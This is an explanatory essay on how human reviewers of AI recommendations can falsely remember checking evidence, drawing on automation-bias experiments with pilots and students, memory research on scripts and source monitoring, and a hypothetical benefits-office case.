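# False memories of verification and the reliability of records of human oversight

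## From checking an AI recommendation to recording the check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence usually means that a person reviews an AI system's output and decides whether to accept it before it takes effect. Organisations keep records of this step, sometimes because the law requires it, and consult them when a decision goes wrong. Those records and the reviewer's own memory are useful only if they match what happened. A mismatch can arise from a false memory of verification, in which a person honestly recalls checking an automated recommendation, or seeing evidence that supported it, but did neither. Verification here means comparing an automated recommendation with evidence that does not come from the system that made it.

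### Forty refusals in an afternoon

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads the documents in each claim and drafts a recommendation with a short summary of reasons. One afternoon an officer receives forty recommended refusals and has four hours to review them, or six minutes each, minus time spent on the phone. The officer opens each summary and clicks a button marked "reviewed and approved".

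In one of the forty files, the summary lists the applicant's monthly earnings as $2,700, above the $2,000 limit. The file contains three scans of payslips for $900 each, but the applicant uploaded one payslip twice. The applicant earned $1,800 and qualifies. Six weeks later, after an appeal, a supervisor asks the officer whether they compared the payslips with the recommendation.

The officer could have verified the summary by opening the payslips and adding them up, but not by rereading it, however carefully, because the summary comes from the system that made the mistake.

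The invented office is close to present practice. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes a plan in Florida's 2027 budget for an AI system that checks eligibility for SNAP, the US food-aid programme, and work in New Hampshire with Google Gemini on the intake of unemployment claims. It adds that a small discrepancy in reported income can remove eligible people from a programme. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a process in which a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, then a language model checks the file and flags possible errors. In the invented office, the AI recommendation comes first, so the officer has no earlier judgement of their own to compare with it.

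### What "reviewed" can refer to

An answer to the supervisor's question could be about any of four things. The first is the act of checking, when the officer did or did not compare the payslips with the figure of $2,700. The second is the officer's memory of that act, which is now six weeks old. If every working afternoon was alike, the officer has made some 1,200 other refusals since. The third is the attestation, the officer's signed statement that a review took place. The fourth is the event log, the computer system's automatic record of pages opened, times and clicks.

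Clicking the button in this office is a sign-off, the recorded act by which a person approves an output. Because the button uses the word "reviewed", the click is also an attestation that the officer reviewed the output. The office has no button for approving a refusal without claiming to have reviewed it.

Any two of the four can disagree:

| Pair | How they come apart in the payslip case |
|---|---|
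| Act and memory | The officer never opened the payslips but recalls adding them up. Or the officer compared them, missed the duplicate, and has forgotten doing so. |
| Act and attestation | The officer read only the summary, then clicked "reviewed and approved". |
| Act and event log | The payslip page stayed open for three minutes while the officer took a phone call. Or the officer used a paper copy, which left no trace in the log. |
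| Memory and attestation | The officer recalls skipping the payslips that day because of the queue, while the file carries the word "reviewed". |
| Memory and event log | The officer recalls opening the payslips, but the log has no entry for that page. |
| Attestation and event log | The approval came four seconds after the officer opened the file, with no document opened in between. |

Official records sometimes misstate the acts they document, even when nobody lies. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) reported that New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had declined requests for emergency food grants on more than 8,000 occasions over six years, with the recorded reason that food was not an essential need. The ministry answered that staff had picked the wrong code from a list in which some options suit only certain payments, and that the wrong code did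 not make the underlying decision incorrect. If that is right, thousands of files give a reason that nobody acted on, and someone reading only the file could not tell. The ministry also said the mistake affected 0.094% of some 8.5 million applications, but that total includes every application its staff processed, so the percentage is of little use for judging how often a refusal of food was recorded with a false reason.

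How informative an attestation is depends partly on how much effort it takes to give. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC that recommends immigration enforcement actions. According to EIN, a British immigration-law information service citing the Guardian's reporting of training documents, officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while those who accept one need not explain. The Home Office, quoted by the information regulator ICO, says that a member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for either. Both accounts may well be accurate, but an acceptance in such a system can follow careful thought or none at all, whereas a rejection at least leaves a written reason.

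Event logs are harder to produce by habit, but they record activity, which is a proxy for checking. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with the help of AI, measured how intensively people verified by their time, clicks and pages visited. On one level of the system's information, participants without special instructions averaged 234 seconds and about 28 clicks. Participants who had been warned about system errors spent about half as long, 121 seconds, but clicked slightly more, 33 times. On that level's detail pages, the warned group stayed longer, 74 seconds against 48. The averages deserve caution because the spread within each group was wide, but they show that which group appears more careful can depend on the measure used.

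Designers of AI systems have begun to specify fuller records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for systems of AI agents. It separates logs, which software emits as it runs, from audit records, which an organisation keeps under rules about retention, access and integrity. Its record of a human decision contains the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. Such entries would belong to the audit trail, meaning all the records, human and automatic, from which someone can later reconstruct a decision. In the payslip case they would show, among other things, whether the scans were on the screen, but not whether the officer noticed that two of them were identical.

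### Why a person approves a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard formulation by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as the officer did in approving the $2,700 refusal. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the office also used the system to flag suspect claims, and the system missed one in which somebody had typed the rent with an extra zero, an officer who looked only at flagged claims would make an omission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds among people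 using prescribing software, who missed prescribing errors when no alert appeared and acted on clinically incorrect alerts. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

Definitions of commission errors differ on whether they require a failure to verify. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes them as acting on erroneous suggestions without verifying them against other sources. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes them more broadly as a human following incorrect directions from the automation. The broader definition suits an inquiry better because a wrong approval is visible from its result, while whether the officer verified anything is usually the point in dispute. It also covers an officer who opened the payslips but misread them.

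The usual explanations of automation bias are effort, trust and shared responsibility. People tend to avoid mental effort, and the harder an output is to verify, the more likely they are to trust it unduly, as Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews. People also trust a system more when it is accurate, so they check a good system less than a poor one. An officer who has seen thirty-nine sound refusals has little reason to expect the fortieth to be wrong. A person who shares a task with a machine may also feel less responsible for the result, much as people do in groups. *Check the box!* tested a remedy for this by telling some participants that they were responsible for the decision. They averaged 207 seconds and 32 clicks, not far from the uninstructed group with the same level of information, given the wide spread. Workplace conditions also contribute. Frontline staff in Poland's public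 employment services over-relied on a profiling algorithm, according to ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), the notice of a seminar by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska. *How Context Matters*, a study of that algorithm, identifies policy, organisation, professional role and technology as influences on how staff oversee it.

Wrong suggestions can sharply reduce caseworkers' accuracy on benefits questions. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-aid rules. The 31 caseworkers who worked without a chatbot averaged 49% correct. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions were right. On the questions the unaided group found easiest, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, which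 means caseworkers gave up answers they would probably have got right alone. The participants were advisers, not officials who decide claims. The experiment also could not measure how often they would have looked something up, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside tools.

In the same experiment, caseworkers also made the opposite mistake of not following correct suggestions. On hard questions, those whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%, compared with 22% for the unaided group, but they would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion. In the transcripts that Wildeman (2026) analysed in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, child welfare workers paid attention to very high and very low machine-generated scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to fit a score. So not every approval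 lacks a check, because some officers do weigh the evidence and agree with the recommendation, though they click the same button as colleagues who weighed nothing.

### Honest error, lying and routine

Suppose the officer sincerely tells the supervisor that the payslips supported the refusal. The officer's memory can be wrong in different ways. The officer may remember evidence that was not there, such as a third payslip with its own date that brought the total to $2,700. Some pilots in simulator experiments similarly recalled indications that had never appeared. Or the scans may have been in the file all along, and the officer remembers opening them but never did. The officer may also have opened the scans for only a few seconds, seen three amounts of $900, and later remembered this as a careful check.

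People often call all of these errors false memory, but different records expose them. The case file alone can refute a memory of a payslip that does not exist. If the payslips exist but the officer falsely remembers opening them, the supervisor needs the event log. If the officer opened the scans but barely read them, the log will seem to confirm the officer's account. A short viewing time may raise doubt, but a long one is weak evidence that the officer read them, because people can look straight at information without taking it in.

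An officer who wrongly states that they checked an AI recommendation may be lying or may have a false memory of checking it. The statement and the harm to the applicant may be the same in both cases, but a threat of punishment can deter only the liar, because the other officer believes the statement is true.

An officer can wrongly attest to a review out of routine, without lying or misremembering. By the thirtieth refusal, "reviewed and approved" may have become the way to close a file and bring up the next, and the officer may click it without thinking about whether "reviewed" is true. The attestation is then wrong from the moment of the click. A false memory can also follow, as when the officer clicks from habit and, six weeks later, sees "reviewed" on the file and comes to recall a review. Sharper warnings about false statements would not correct that memory, and the screen would still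 offer only one button after any training about memory.

### How much a record should count

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a record of a check should raise our belief that the officer checked. The odds that the officer checked, given the record, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the chance of such a record if the officer checked, divided by the chance of the same record if the officer did not.

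Suppose the supervisor, before looking at the file, thinks there is a 50% chance that the officer compared the payslips. If officers click "reviewed and approved" on every refusal, checked or unchecked, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 50%. If they always click it after a check but only half the time without one, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 67%. If they still click it after every check but on only one in twenty unchecked files, the ratio is 20 and the estimate rises to 95%. The button's wording is the same in all three cases, and only the rate at which officers click it without checking differs.

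The same calculation works for the officer's recollection, provided that it is separate evidence. If the officer consults the file, sees "reviewed" and infers that a comparison must have happened, the recollection is based on the click and adds no evidence. Computer records also need their own ratio. Kahn and colleagues describe how 736 British sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted because people accepted figures from the Post Office's faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

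The calculation changes again when the supervisor learns that the refusal was wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes, for a simulation, that human review corrects 80% of the real errors that reach it. Those are errors that the AI has correctly pointed out, which should be easier to confirm than the AI's own mistakes. If the same rate applied to the payslip case, an officer who checked would approve the wrong refusal one time in five, while an officer who did not check would approve it every time. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.2, so the supervisor's belief that a check took place should drop from one half to about one in six. If checks catch only one such error in five, the ratio is 0.8 and the belief should drop only to 44%.

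## Experiments in which operators reported evidence they had not seen

### A fire message without a fire

The clearest reports of evidence that was never there come from professional pilots in a flight simulator. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew a part-task simulation, which reproduces only some of the work of a cockpit, and had opportunities to make both omission and commission errors.

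In one event, a false message reported that an engine was on fire. The other indications that would have confirmed a fire were absent, which pilots could have checked on the instruments. Every pilot shut the engine down. In a debriefing, 67% of them said they had seen at least one sign of fire besides the message. The researchers called such reports phantom memory. According to the summary by Mosier and colleagues, pilots tended to wrongly "remember" expected cues "when describing their decision-making processes".

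In a questionnaire after the trials, the pilots also said that a fire message alone would not justify shutting down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). By that standard, the shutdown was a mistake unless something else had indicated a fire, and two-thirds of them recalled that something else had. Because they stated the standard after the flight, it is not clear that they broke a rule they already held. The standard may partly describe how they thought a careful pilot ought to act.

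The remaining third also shut the engine down but reported no sign other than the message. So pilots could act on the message without a phantom memory, and the others may have formed theirs only after deciding.

The precision of the 67% figure depends on how many pilots it is based on. If 16 of 24 pilots had phantom memories, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, would run from 45% to 84%. If 40 of 60 did, it would run from 53% to 78%. Phantom memory would be common in either case, but neither result would justify saying that it affects two-thirds of pilots in general.

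Even a rough rate of this size makes a pilot's recollection weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks a second sign of fire was equally likely to be present or absent, and a pilot who acted on the message then reports seeing one. If every pilot who saw a sign would report it, and 67% of those who saw none would also report one, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.67, or about 1.5. The report should raise the investigator's probability that a sign was present from 50% to only 60%.

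### Crews of two

Phantom memory also occurred when pilots flew in pairs, although a second pilot might be expected to correct a colleague who recalls a warning that never appeared. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes the effect in both the 1998 study and a 2001 follow-up with air crews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell. It discusses the two studies together and gives no separate rate for the crews.

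Skitka notes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, that the parallel simulation with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center had only two-person crews, with no pilots flying alone for comparison. This design can show that phantom memory occurs even when a colleague is present, but not whether a colleague's presence makes it rarer.

Skitka's group ran the missing comparison with students, but measured errors rather than memory. It assigned 144 students to a desktop flight simulation, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and an automated aid announced when they had to respond. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always accurate. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's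 other duties.

The aid gave six false instructions, and participants could have caught each one by looking at the map or gauges. On average they followed 3.25 of them, and pairs did no better than students who worked alone. In the journal version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also conclude that teams and solo performers were equally likely to follow instructions that other information contradicted. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

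This experiment did not measure phantom memory, because nobody asked the students which gauges they remembered seeing. Its results do make it less likely that a second person reliably prevents the original error. In a related experiment with 80 students, Skitka compared performance with belief and found that students who followed more false instructions were also more inclined to think the aid had made their responses more accurate. The belief had some basis, because students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But it was an opinion about the aid rather than a memory of a reading that was never on the screen.

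### A task that recorded every reading

A debriefing cannot establish where a pilot looked before shutting down an engine. The task used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) comes closer to establishing what an operator looked at. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that kept a space capsule's oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the participant had to find the cause and send the right repair order. In most conditions, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis.

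Participants could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of past values. Each was hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. The click log therefore recorded every reading the participant had opened.

The researchers also identified the readings a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, because the readings alone could not distinguish between two possible faults. A complete check meant opening all the necessary readings and carrying out any necessary actions. This fits the meaning of verification used here, since the readings came from the life-support system and not from the aid.

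In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked without an aid and 42 worked with one of three versions of it. All 56 had completed a long training session and passed a test on the faults. The researchers warned those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly.

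Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 (61%, 95% confidence interval 36% to 83%) had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had made an incomplete check. The interval is so wide that complete checkers could be a minority or a large majority of those who make this error.

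The students who caught the error opened about as many readings as those who missed it. While the aid was right, the two groups also spent about the same time on each reading. When it was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace. Those who slowed down may have done so because they had already noticed the conflict, so the difference does not show how long a person must look to notice it.

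Manzey and colleagues interpret this as looking but not seeing, meaning that the students kept opening readings out of routine but stopped paying much attention to the contents. The researchers thought it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the readings, because the training was thorough and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the display showing the mode of their flight-management system but still made errors about the mode. However, the first experiment could not show whether this interpretation was right, because the researchers did not ask participants what they had seen.

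### What the checkers could report

The second experiment added that question. Another 88 engineering students used the version of the aid that carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed its diagnosis. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some then received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others received 20. All had been told that the session would last five half-hour blocks, so they could not predict when it would actually end.

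The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. Participants then answered a standard questionnaire about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to one another. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported results from the same 88 people, so the two papers count as one experiment.

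Eleven participants followed the wrong diagnosis. The log showed that six of them had not opened everything they needed. The other five had made a complete check, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen:

| Participants who followed the wrong diagnosis | Number |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all, but said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low | 3 |
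| Had opened them all, but could not recall a critical relation between two readings | 1 |
| Had opened them all and could report the contradiction | 1 |

The three participants who reported a normal nitrogen flow most resemble the pilots. The aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow, so the reading they remembered supported the advice, although the reading on the screen had contradicted it. The participant who could report the contradiction had followed the diagnosis anyway and gave no clear reason. Manzey and colleagues treat this case as discounting, in which a person knows of contrary evidence but gives more weight to the automated advice.

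Four out of five is 80%, but with only five people, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99.5%. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which at least four of five people would fail only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer would fail only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025. The result is therefore compatible with poor recall in fewer than a third of such cases or in nearly all of them.

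The 77 participants who caught the error remembered much better. Only four of them (5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. If recall were unrelated to catching the error, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments, by Fisher's exact test. But the comparison is less striking than that figure suggests, because a person normally has to take in a contradictory reading to catch the error. Grouping participants by whether they caught it therefore partly groups them by whether they took in the reading. The failures also differed in kind, since three of the four poor reporters among the complete checkers gave a definite but false value.

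The rate of false reports also depends on the denominator. Three students falsely reported a normal reading, which is 60% of the five complete checkers who followed the advice, 27% of the 11 participants who followed it, and 3% of all 88 participants. The pilots' figure of 67% is a share of everyone who received the fire message, all of whom acted on it, so the closest match in the second experiment is the 27%, with an interval from 6% to 61%. This comparison is still rough, because the pilots could report any of several further signs of fire, while the students answered specific questions about readings they had just opened.

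Participants' trust ratings were also a poor guide to how much they checked the aid. Those who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start trusted it less at first, but their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Even so, throughout the longer sessions they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among participants without that early experience. In the experiment as a whole, two of the 44 people who had seen the aid fail followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

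### Misperception, reconstruction or justification

A person who reports evidence they did not see may have misperceived the instruments at the time, filled in the missing evidence when recalling the event, or offered it to an interviewer as a justification. The pilots and the students may have erred in different ways.

Mosier favours misperception as the explanation. On this account, experience can give a pilot a false sense that the instruments agree, through "the tendency to see what he or she expects to see". A pilot who had read the fire message would glance at a normal instrument and see a sign of fire. The cockpit study is compatible with this. There was no fire indication, so pilots who reported one were not correctly remembering it. But because the evidence comes from what they said afterwards, we cannot tell whether they saw a false indication during the flight or came up with it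 in the debriefing.

The life-support experiments give somewhat better support for misperception. According to the log, the five complete checkers did open the critical readings, and in the first experiment the students who missed the error did not change pace when the readings contradicted the aid. But the time spent on a reading may not distinguish a person who sees a low flow as normal from one who takes in no value at all. In the second case, the normal value must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the question that follows.

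Reconstruction could explain why pilots reported a sign they had not seen. A pilot might reason, without noticing it, that they had shut down an engine, that they would never do so on a message alone, and that there must therefore have been another sign. If the pilot then remembers this conclusion as something they saw, they have made an error in source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a memory came from. The cockpit study does not rule this out.

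The second life-support experiment rules out only the slower forms of reconstruction. Participants answered the questions immediately after the task, so they did not have weeks to forget or colleagues to tell them what had happened. But they had been trained on which readings went with which fault. The questionnaire also asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed. If that question came first, as it does in the published description, it reminded participants of the diagnosis just before they described the evidence. A participant with no clear memory of the nitrogen flow could have inferred a normal value within seconds.

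All three false values fitted the aid's diagnosis, as expected from either misperception or reconstruction. Random guessing is a less natural explanation, but three cases are too few to rule it out. If a guess were equally likely to fit or contradict the diagnosis, all three would fit by chance one time in eight.

Justification is hardest to rule out as an explanation in the cockpit study, where professional pilots who had shut down a healthy engine were explaining the decision to researchers. Mosier writes that they justified the shutdown by the signs they recalled. They may have been sincere, since people can believe reasons that occurred to them only after they acted. But asking people to explain a decision encourages them to give reasons, and researchers cannot tell from a debriefing whether they are hearing a sincere memory or a convenient answer.

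Participants had less room to justify themselves in the life-support questionnaire because the questions were about facts on the display. At least one participant was also willing to give an embarrassing answer, admitting to having known about the contradictory readings. But the researchers had told everyone to check the diagnoses, so answering "I did not notice" would have meant admitting a poor check. Deliberate self-defence is therefore less likely with this design, but still possible.

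A better experiment could separate the three explanations by varying when and how participants are questioned. Researchers could interrupt some participants after they had opened a reading but before they had accepted the diagnosis, when they would not yet have a decision to justify. They could pay others for accurate recall, which should reduce convenient answers more than honest errors. They could also show the same readings to people who received no diagnosis. Skitka points out that commission errors are logically possible only when there is an automated aid to follow, but anyone can misreport a reading. Comparison with the unaided group would show how much of the misreporting the advice had caused.

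### Remembering the evidence and remembering the check

These experiments mostly show false memory of evidence. The pilots recalled signs of fire that were absent, and the students recalled the flow as normal when it was low. Their errors resemble that of the benefits officer who recalls a third payslip with its own date, rather than that of the officer who recalls opening scans that were never opened.

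A false memory of evidence can overlap with a false memory of checking. A pilot who claims to have seen another fire indication also implies having looked at it, and may not have looked. But the debriefing provides evidence only about the reported indication, and the pilot may well have looked at the instrument while it showed a normal value. The distinction is clearer among the students, because the log confirms that the three who gave a false flow reading had opened it. They correctly remembered checking but were wrong about what the check had shown.

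The second experiment collected the data needed to test directly for false memories of checking. It asked participants which readings they had opened, and the log recorded which ones they had actually opened. A researcher could therefore count the readings that participants claimed to have opened but had not. Manzey and colleagues do not report this count, and it appears that no published experiment does, although one could exist in a neighbouring field.

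Even with that count, the experiment would have provided little evidence of how common such memories are. Only participants who skipped a check could falsely claim to have made it, and most participants opened nearly all the readings they needed. Six of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one reading. If none of the six had made a false claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still extend to 46%. A useful study would need many more people who skip checks and would need to ask them about each check separately, since a person who opened three readings out of four may honestly answer "yes" when asked whether they checked.

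These results also have limited bearing on people who review AI outputs because the participants and machines were different. The students learned their task within days and used the aid for a few hours at most, whereas habits at work form over months or years, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. The pilots were experienced, but they were responding to an alarm in a simulator. None of the participants used a modern AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. That evidence gives reason to expect people to follow wrong AI advice in some settings, but the pilots also reported evidence they had not seen. These experiments did not measure how often people who follow wrong AI advice later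 remember evidence or checks that never existed.

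## How memory can supply a check that was not made

Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers remember making checks they skipped, but psychologists have studied several processes that could produce such a memory. Their experiments used stories, household objects and simple computer tasks, and none involved a person approving an AI recommendation. The experiments show some of the conditions under which people claim to have done things they did not do, and how often this happens.

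### Filling in the usual steps

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in 1932 that people usually remember parts of an event and fill the gaps with what they know about similar events. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory, as opposed to reproductive memory, which is the accurate repetition of learned material. Bartlett had people read a folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it down from memory repeatedly over time. Their errors increased with each version.

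Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, noted that nobody had yet successfully replicated this famous result and that several partial attempts had failed. In some experiments after Bartlett's, people's recall of prose even improved over repeated tests, with very few errors, when the delays were short. Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure more closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that distortions grew. A benefits officer who answers a supervisor's question after six weeks is well within the period in which details can be forgotten.

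People fill gaps in memory most easily when an event follows a routine. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, used the word "script" for a person's knowledge of what normally happens in a familiar activity. They asked people to describe activities such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a dentist, and the descriptions largely agreed on the characters, props, actions and order of the actions. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* reports, from several experiments of that period, that people who read a story based on such a script tend to recall typical actions that the story left out, or to recognise them wrongly on a test. For example, after reading about a man who orders, eats and leaves, a reader may recall that he paid.

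There are two main accounts of how memory supplies a check that was not made. *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities* (Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer, 1979) tested the idea that memory for a restaurant visit consists of a pointer to the general restaurant script, plus a tag for each action that is not typical of it. On this account, a reader keeps no separate record of a customer paying, whether or not the story mentioned it. Bower and colleagues proposed instead that readers also record the ordinary actions they read about. A supervisor should learn more by asking early if people record ordinary steps and then forget them, but even asking the same afternoon may not help much if they never record them.

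Suppose the benefits officer normally opens the AI system's summary, opens the payslips, adds them up and clicks "reviewed and approved". On one file the phone rings, and the officer clicks without opening the payslips. If the officer notices the omission, they may remember it because it is unusual. If not, the file seems like all the others, and the officer's memory fills in the missing sum from the usual routine. This kind of false memory should therefore be most likely in a conscientious officer who nearly always checks. An officer who never opens payslips has no such habit and would have to get the step from elsewhere, perhaps the training manual's description of a review. However, the script experiments tested memory for stories, so applying them to a person's own actions is an inference.

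In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations* (2003), Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found 13 reports of airline crews who had landed without clearance. In all but one, the crew had forgotten to change the radio from the approach controller's frequency to the tower's. The researchers point out that a crew so close to the runway has nearly always received its clearance. Pilots who do think about whether they have clearance can confuse the present flight with the many earlier ones they remember.

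Interruptions make it easier to miss a step without noticing. *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (Dismukes, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants answered blocks of exam-style questions and were sometimes interrupted by a different block. They had to remember to return to the unfinished block, and did so only 48% of the time. A four-second pause at the start of the interruption raised this to 65%, and a message saying that the interruption had ended raised it to 90%. The experiment did not measure whether those who forgot believed they had finished. But in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, Dismukes speculates that pilots may believe an unfinished task is done because they remember starting it and have completed it thousands of times before.

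The same chapter describes the crash of Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988, which killed 14 people. A controller unexpectedly moved the aircraft to the front of the queue while the crew was running its checklists. When the flight engineer read out the item for the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give a large aircraft enough lift at take-off, the first officer quickly replied "Fifteen, fifteen, green light". That was the correct reply for flaps and slats in the take-off position, but the crew had forgotten to set them. The first officer may have replied out of habit, looked at the indicators without taking them in, or believed that the crew had set the flaps as on every other flight, and the reply would have been the same in each case.

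### Judging where a memory came from

Scripts can explain why a skipped step comes to mind, but not why a person believes they did it. The most widely used explanation for that is the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out in 1993. According to the framework, as described in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* (Lange, Hollins and Bach, 2017), people do not store a memory with an explicit label for its origin, but infer the origin when they remember, from features such as what they saw, felt and thought at the time. They can misjudge it because they took in too few of these features, because they do not examine them when remembering, or because two origins left similar ones.

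The benefits officer has several memories that could be mistaken for a memory of checking the payslips. The officer may have meant to open the scans and pictured doing so. They may also have read the earnings in the AI system's summary, seen a colleague add up payslips, or added up those in the next file. Office work on a screen is also harder to tell apart in memory than most physical tasks, because opening one scan is much like opening another.

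Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, tested whether imagining an action can lead people to remember performing it. In the first session, subjects heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They also performed some of the actions and imagined performing others. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. In a final test, they said which actions had occurred in the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard them. The more often subjects had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first, even when the first session had not included that action.

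Imagining an action once can be enough to create a false memory of performing it. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined actions, some of them bizarre. Two weeks later, some participants falsely remembered performing actions they had imagined only once. An officer who intends to compare the payslips after a phone call, and then forgets, has probably pictured the comparison at least briefly. That mental image may contribute to a false memory of checking, although nobody seems to have tested this with real intentions at work.

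Watching someone else can have a similar effect, which a team led by Isabel Lindner first reported in 2010 and named observation inflation. In those experiments, people more often claimed to have performed an action after watching a video of it than after rereading the instruction. Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012), in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, repeated the procedure with 58 students. Each student received 40 instructions, such as "Shake the bottle", and performed half of the actions but only read the others aloud. They then watched videos of an actor performing half of the actions they had performed and half of those they had only read. Two weeks later, in a surprise test, they had to say whether they had performed, read or not encountered each action in the first phase.

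The 58 students were fair-skinned, and 20 of them saw a fair-skinned actor. Those 20 said "performed" at these rates:

| What the student had done | Also watched the video | Did not watch the video |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the action | 79% | 46% |
| Only read the instruction | 27% | 6% |

Watching the video made students more than four times as likely to claim they had performed an action they had only read about. The increase was smaller when the actor had dark skin (from 5% to 18%) or wore black gloves (from 8% to 24%). Students claimed to have performed only 1% or 2% of entirely new actions, so they were not simply answering "performed" to everything.

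Watching the videos also helped students remember actions they had performed, but it made their claims to have performed an action less reliable. Without a video, students said "performed" about eight times as often for actions they had performed as for actions they had only read. With a video, they said it only about three times as often. If students had performed half of the actions and only read the other half, a claim would be right 88% of the time without the video and 75% with it. Similarly, a reviewer who has watched others do the same checks could have more memories of checking, but less reliable ones. But attention probably matters. In *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017) had some of their 54 participants concentrate on background objects in the videos instead of the actor, and concluded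 that the effect depends on attending to the action.

In the study closest to working with an AI system, *Observation inflation as source confusion*, Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024) used a simple artificial agent called SAM. People on their own computers dragged pictures of objects into a box, ordered SAM to do it while they watched, or only read the instruction. A day later, 49 participants were asked whether they had performed each action. They said yes for 62% of the actions they had ordered SAM to perform and 47% of those they had only read about. In a second experiment, 65 other participants could answer "performed", "commanded", "read" or "new". They answered "performed" for 26% of SAM's actions and 21% of those they had only read about, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

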